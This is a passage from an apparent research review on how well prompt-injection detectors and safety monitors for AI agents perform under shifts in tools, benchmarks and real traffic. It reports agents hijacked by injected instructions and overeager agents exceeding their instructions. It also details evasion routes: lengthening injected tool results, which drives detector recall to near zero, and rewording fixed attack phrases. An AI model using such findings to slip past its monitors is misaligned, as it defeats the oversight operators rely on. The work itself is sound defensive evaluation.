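Going from the first row to the last lowers precision as much as a drop in the attack rate from 2% to 0.6% would. The 27% share comes from how many sessions of each kind Pinjari and Saint-Germain generated, and was not measured from real traffic. An operator whose agents often handle security warnings and urgent invoices could face a higher share. Reporting a separate FPR for each kind of negative lets operators calculate precision for their own mix.

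A detector may do badly on hard negatives because it never saw any in training. *Before Retrieval Begins* (2026) tests classifiers for flagging harmful requests before an agent acts on them. The original negatives were requests with the harmful topic removed, which made them easy to recognise. The researchers then added 296 harmless requests on the same topics, such as requests for educational or protective material. At its original threshold, a classifier trained without these hard negatives flagged 91% to 100% of them. After retraining with them, it caught at least 98.4% of harmful requests at a 5% FPR. The new negatives also came from a language model and followed fixed templates, so real requests may be harder.

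Unsuitable negatives can also make a detector look good when it has learned something irrelevant. *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection* (2026) studies probes, small classifiers that read a language model's internal activity. Standard evaluations take negatives from other moments in attacked runs, before or after the injection. With these negatives, simple statistics about the conversation, mostly the position within it, reached an AUC-ROC of 0.91 to 0.98 on six text agents, close to the 0.93 to 0.98 that trained probes had scored in earlier work. A high score on this test is therefore weak evidence that a probe recognises injections.

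The mix of attacks affects recall in the same way. Pinjari and Saint-Germain tested their own simple logistic regression on three kinds of attack. It caught 88.0% of sessions in which the agent served the attacker in every step after the injection, 23.1% of delayed attacks, and only 8.2% of sessions in which the agent complied briefly and then recovered. Overall recall was as high as 55.4% because the first kind makes up 57% of AgentDrift's attacks. If the three kinds were equally common, recall would be about 40%.

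### When the agent uses new tools

Agents often gain new tools after a detector is trained. Abbasi and colleagues simulated this by hiding tool names in the test data, so that the detectors treated those tools as unknown. They changed nothing else in the sessions.

| Detector | AUC-ROC, all tools known | AUC-ROC, none known | FPR, all tools known | FPR, none known |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, behaviour and tools | 0.879 | 0.787 | 19.2% | 65.7% |
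| Sequence model | 0.936 | 0.674 | 4.5% | 73.7% |

The logistic regression's FPR more than tripled even though its threshold was fixed. At that FPR and a 2% attack rate, its precision would be at most 3%, even if it caught every attack. With about half of the tool calls unknown, it already ranked sessions no better than the simpler behaviour-only version, whose AUC-ROC stayed at 0.830.

When every tool is unknown, all the tool counts are zero. Few training sessions looked like this, and the logistic regression adds the same amount to every session's score. In tests with all the tools of one domain held out, this multiplied the estimated odds of an attack by five to seven. The ranking stays the same, so the shift doesn't affect AUC-ROC or AUC-PR, but it can make a fixed threshold useless. The fall in AUC-ROC occurs because the detector learned its weights for behaviour together with the tool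 counts, and those weights work less well alone.

The researchers largely fixed the sequence model by hiding a random fifth of the tool names during training. Its FPR then stayed between 5.3% and 7.0% however many names they hid in testing, but its AUC-ROC still fell from 0.943 to 0.794. The fix therefore improved performance at the threshold more than it improved the ranking.

A detector's threshold can also fail when none of its inputs are missing. One of the study's detectors, whose design comes from *DriftNet* (2026), reads an embedding of each step, so even an unfamiliar tool name gives it an input. Its FPR was 0.1% on familiar domains, but 10.6% on web sessions when the researchers left web browsing out of the training data. When they left out banking, the larger problem was recall, which fell from about 80% to 34.5% on banking sessions. Its AUC-ROC was still above 0.9 in every domain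 left out.

An operator without labelled attacks can reset the threshold to produce a chosen alert rate on recent traffic. Abbasi and colleagues tried this with 200 unlabelled sessions from each new domain. It lowered the logistic regression's average FPR from 50–72% to 22–31%. But at a 2% attack rate, the sequence model's recall fell to 12–27%. Resetting the threshold can keep the number of alerts manageable, but it doesn't change how well the model ranks attacks above normal sessions.

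Smaller shifts occur between collections of ordinary conversations. *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* (2026) set thresholds to flag 1% of 10,000 harmless opening messages from WildChat, a collection of real users' chats. The same thresholds flagged 2.0% to 3.6% of similar messages from another collection, LMSYS-Chat. In the running example, the same increase in false positives would lower the operator's precision at 90% recall from 8.3% to between 2.4% and 4.3%.

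### Moving to another benchmark

Detectors trained on AgentDrift did no better than chance on AgentDojo, with AUC-ROC between 0.47 and 0.52. At its original threshold, the logistic regression flagged 22.4% of benign runs and 22.5% of compromised ones. The same designs scored between 0.74 and 0.996 when the researchers trained them on other AgentDojo tasks, so detection on AgentDojo is possible.

The best scores within each benchmark depended heavily on how its creators made the data. The classifier that reads every word had an AUC-ROC of 0.999 on AgentDrift, where each category of session has its own writing template. For example, "2026" appears in 74% of benign training sessions, 4.6% of attacked ones and no hard negatives. Removing all digits hardly changed the score, so the data must contain many other such clues. In AgentDojo, 99.6% of compromised runs contain at least one of five fixed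 attack phrases, and no benign run does. A rule that checks only for those phrases has an AUC-ROC of 0.998, but an attacker could evade it by rewording the attack.

Another clue was the length of tool results, which tend to be shorter in AgentDrift's attacked sessions. When the researchers added 1,200 characters to the tool result that carried each injection, recall fell from 77.1% to 3.3% for the logistic regression and from 68.2% to zero for the sequence model. They did not check whether the longer injections would still fool an agent, and the study has no attacker who learns from the detector's responses. But an attacker who controls a web page can easily make it longer, so recall on fixed attacks may greatly overstate recall on real ones.

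AlignmentCheck, the detector described earlier that asks a language model about the agent's latest action, did much better on AgentDojo. It is part of Meta's LlamaFirewall and needs no training on either benchmark. It doesn't see the tool results, so it never reads the injected text. Abbasi and colleagues ran it with two language models and used its own rule, which flags a session if it finds any action suspicious:

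| Language model | Test set | AUC-ROC | Attacks flagged | Negatives flagged | Precision at a 2% attack rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 | AgentDojo | 0.930 | 90.0% | 17.3% | 9.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | AgentDojo | 0.934 | 88.3% | 3.8% | 32.0% |
| Llama 3.3 | AgentDrift | 0.856 | 84.7% | 22.1% | 7.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | AgentDrift | 0.817 | 87.4% | 31.3% | 5.4% |

With Llama, an openly available model, precision on the recorded AgentDojo runs is about 97%, meaning that about 97% of alarms are correct, because 85% of those runs are compromised. At a 2% attack rate, the same recall and FPR give a precision of 9.6%. The Claude version has almost the same AUC-ROC on AgentDojo but more than three times the precision at the 2% rate. But its precision on AgentDrift is the lowest in the table, so neither model is clearly the better choice for a new operator.

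The AgentDojo figures are also uncertain because there are only 392 benign runs. Claude's FPR of 3.8% corresponds to about 15 false alarms, and the 95% interval for its precision runs from 20% to 59%. The researchers excluded runs with fewer than two tool calls, which removed 236 benign runs but only 70 compromised ones. Meta tested the AlignmentCheck prompt on AgentDojo, so it may have tuned the prompt to that benchmark. AgentDrift may also favour Llama, because a Llama model wrote its sessions.

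*Passing the Test You Trained On* (Liu, 2026) found similar problems in fifteen publicly released detectors that check individual tool results for injected instructions before an agent reads them. Liu obtained harmless tool results by replaying the correct tool calls for tasks in AgentDojo and in τ-bench, a simulation of customer service for a shop and an airline. The third test set was BIPIA, a collection of injections in emails, tables and answers to coding questions.

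The detector PIGuard caught 95.1% of the injections in BIPIA at a 1% FPR, but only 2.1% of those in AgentDojo. Its training data included 1,116 complete BIPIA inputs. Meta's larger PromptGuard 2 model caught 97.5% of attacks at the same FPR on Meta's own test set, but in Liu's tests it caught 69.4% on AgentDojo, 57.9% on τ-bench and 10.4% on BIPIA. This comparison also reflects a change in the kind of attack, because Meta's test used jailbreaks and Liu's used instructions planted in data. Liu set each 1% threshold on the same negatives used for testing, which favours the detectors.

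The ranking of detectors by false-positive rate was more consistent between the two agent benchmarks, with a rank correlation of 0.67, but individual rates could still change greatly. Prismor's rate rose from 6.5% on AgentDojo to 46.2% on τ-bench, while the rate for the first version of PromptGuard fell from 31.9% to 4.8%. Rates on ordinary text were also a poor guide to rates on tool results. ProtectAI v2 flagged 0.5% of web pages and 1.2% of emails, but 30.1% of harmless AgentDojo tool results, enough to interrupt 69.1% of tasks.

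### Evidence from real traffic

Companies that monitor real agents have published some results, but for different detectors and different kinds of harm. Anthropic's classifier for Claude Code missed 17% of 52 real overeager actions and 5.7% of 1,000 synthetic attempts to steal data. The classifier looks better on the synthetic set, but part of the gap may be because data theft is easier to recognise than an agent exceeding its instructions.

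Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) adds results from two more test sets. The classifier missed 11% of 1,053 dangerous commands shown to paid testers in a study of how people approve an agent's requests. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, made the second set by inserting synthetic attacks into real coding sessions. The classifier missed 12% of these attacks at first and 7% after Anthropic improved it. Anthropic warns against treating the 7% as the miss rate on real traffic. The classifier changed between some of these tests, so the differences don't come only from the test sets.

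Results from Uber are more encouraging than those of Abbasi and colleagues. In *ADR*, Li, Hu and colleagues (2026) describe a monitor that handles more than 10,000 agent sessions a day at the company. A language model screens every session, and a second stage investigates the suspicious ones by checking the tools' source code and company policies. The test set, built from company records, has 42 malicious tasks and 260 benign ones. The monitor caught 67% of the malicious tasks with no false alarms, while three earlier systems, including LlamaFirewall, raised up to 40 false alarms. Li and colleagues favoured precision over recall because each alarm at Uber starts an expensive investigation.

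However, the test set had only 260 benign tasks, so the monitor's true FPR could be as high as about 1.1%, or more than 100 false alarms a day at Uber. Its precision would then be about 54% at a 2% attack rate and 6% at 0.1%. A separate tool that blocks leaks of passwords and other credentials has stronger evidence from actual use, where its precision was 97.2% (206 of 212 credentials) across hundreds of thousands of sessions. High precision is therefore possible even for very rare events, at least when the anomaly is as well defined as a leaked password.

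OpenAI's monitoring suggests that serious problems may be much rarer than the 1% to 10% that Abbasi and colleagues considered. SecurityBrief New Zealand reported that OpenAI monitored tens of millions of trajectories from its own coding agents over five months. About 1,000 raised moderate-severity alarms, many of them caused by OpenAI's own tests, and no real conversation reached the highest level. If there were 20 million trajectories, that is one moderate alarm per 20,000. The logistic regression, with its FPR of 19.2%, would have raised nearly four million false alarms on the same trajectories.

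The low alarm rate also means that OpenAI's monitor must have a very low FPR at that level of severity, since the 1,000 includes false alarms. Its recall is harder to judge. The monitor flagged every case that employees had reported separately, but employees probably notice mainly the more obvious ones.

The same difficulty arises whenever nobody knows which real cases are anomalies. *Measuring Real-World Prompt Injection Attacks in LLM-based Resume Screening* (2026) searched real job applications for hidden instructions to the software that screens them. The researchers checked 100 random résumés that their detectors had passed and found no hidden instructions. But up to about 3% of the passed résumés could still contain them, and measuring recall exactly would require reading all of those résumés. The researchers therefore treat their measured rates of hidden instructions as lower bounds.
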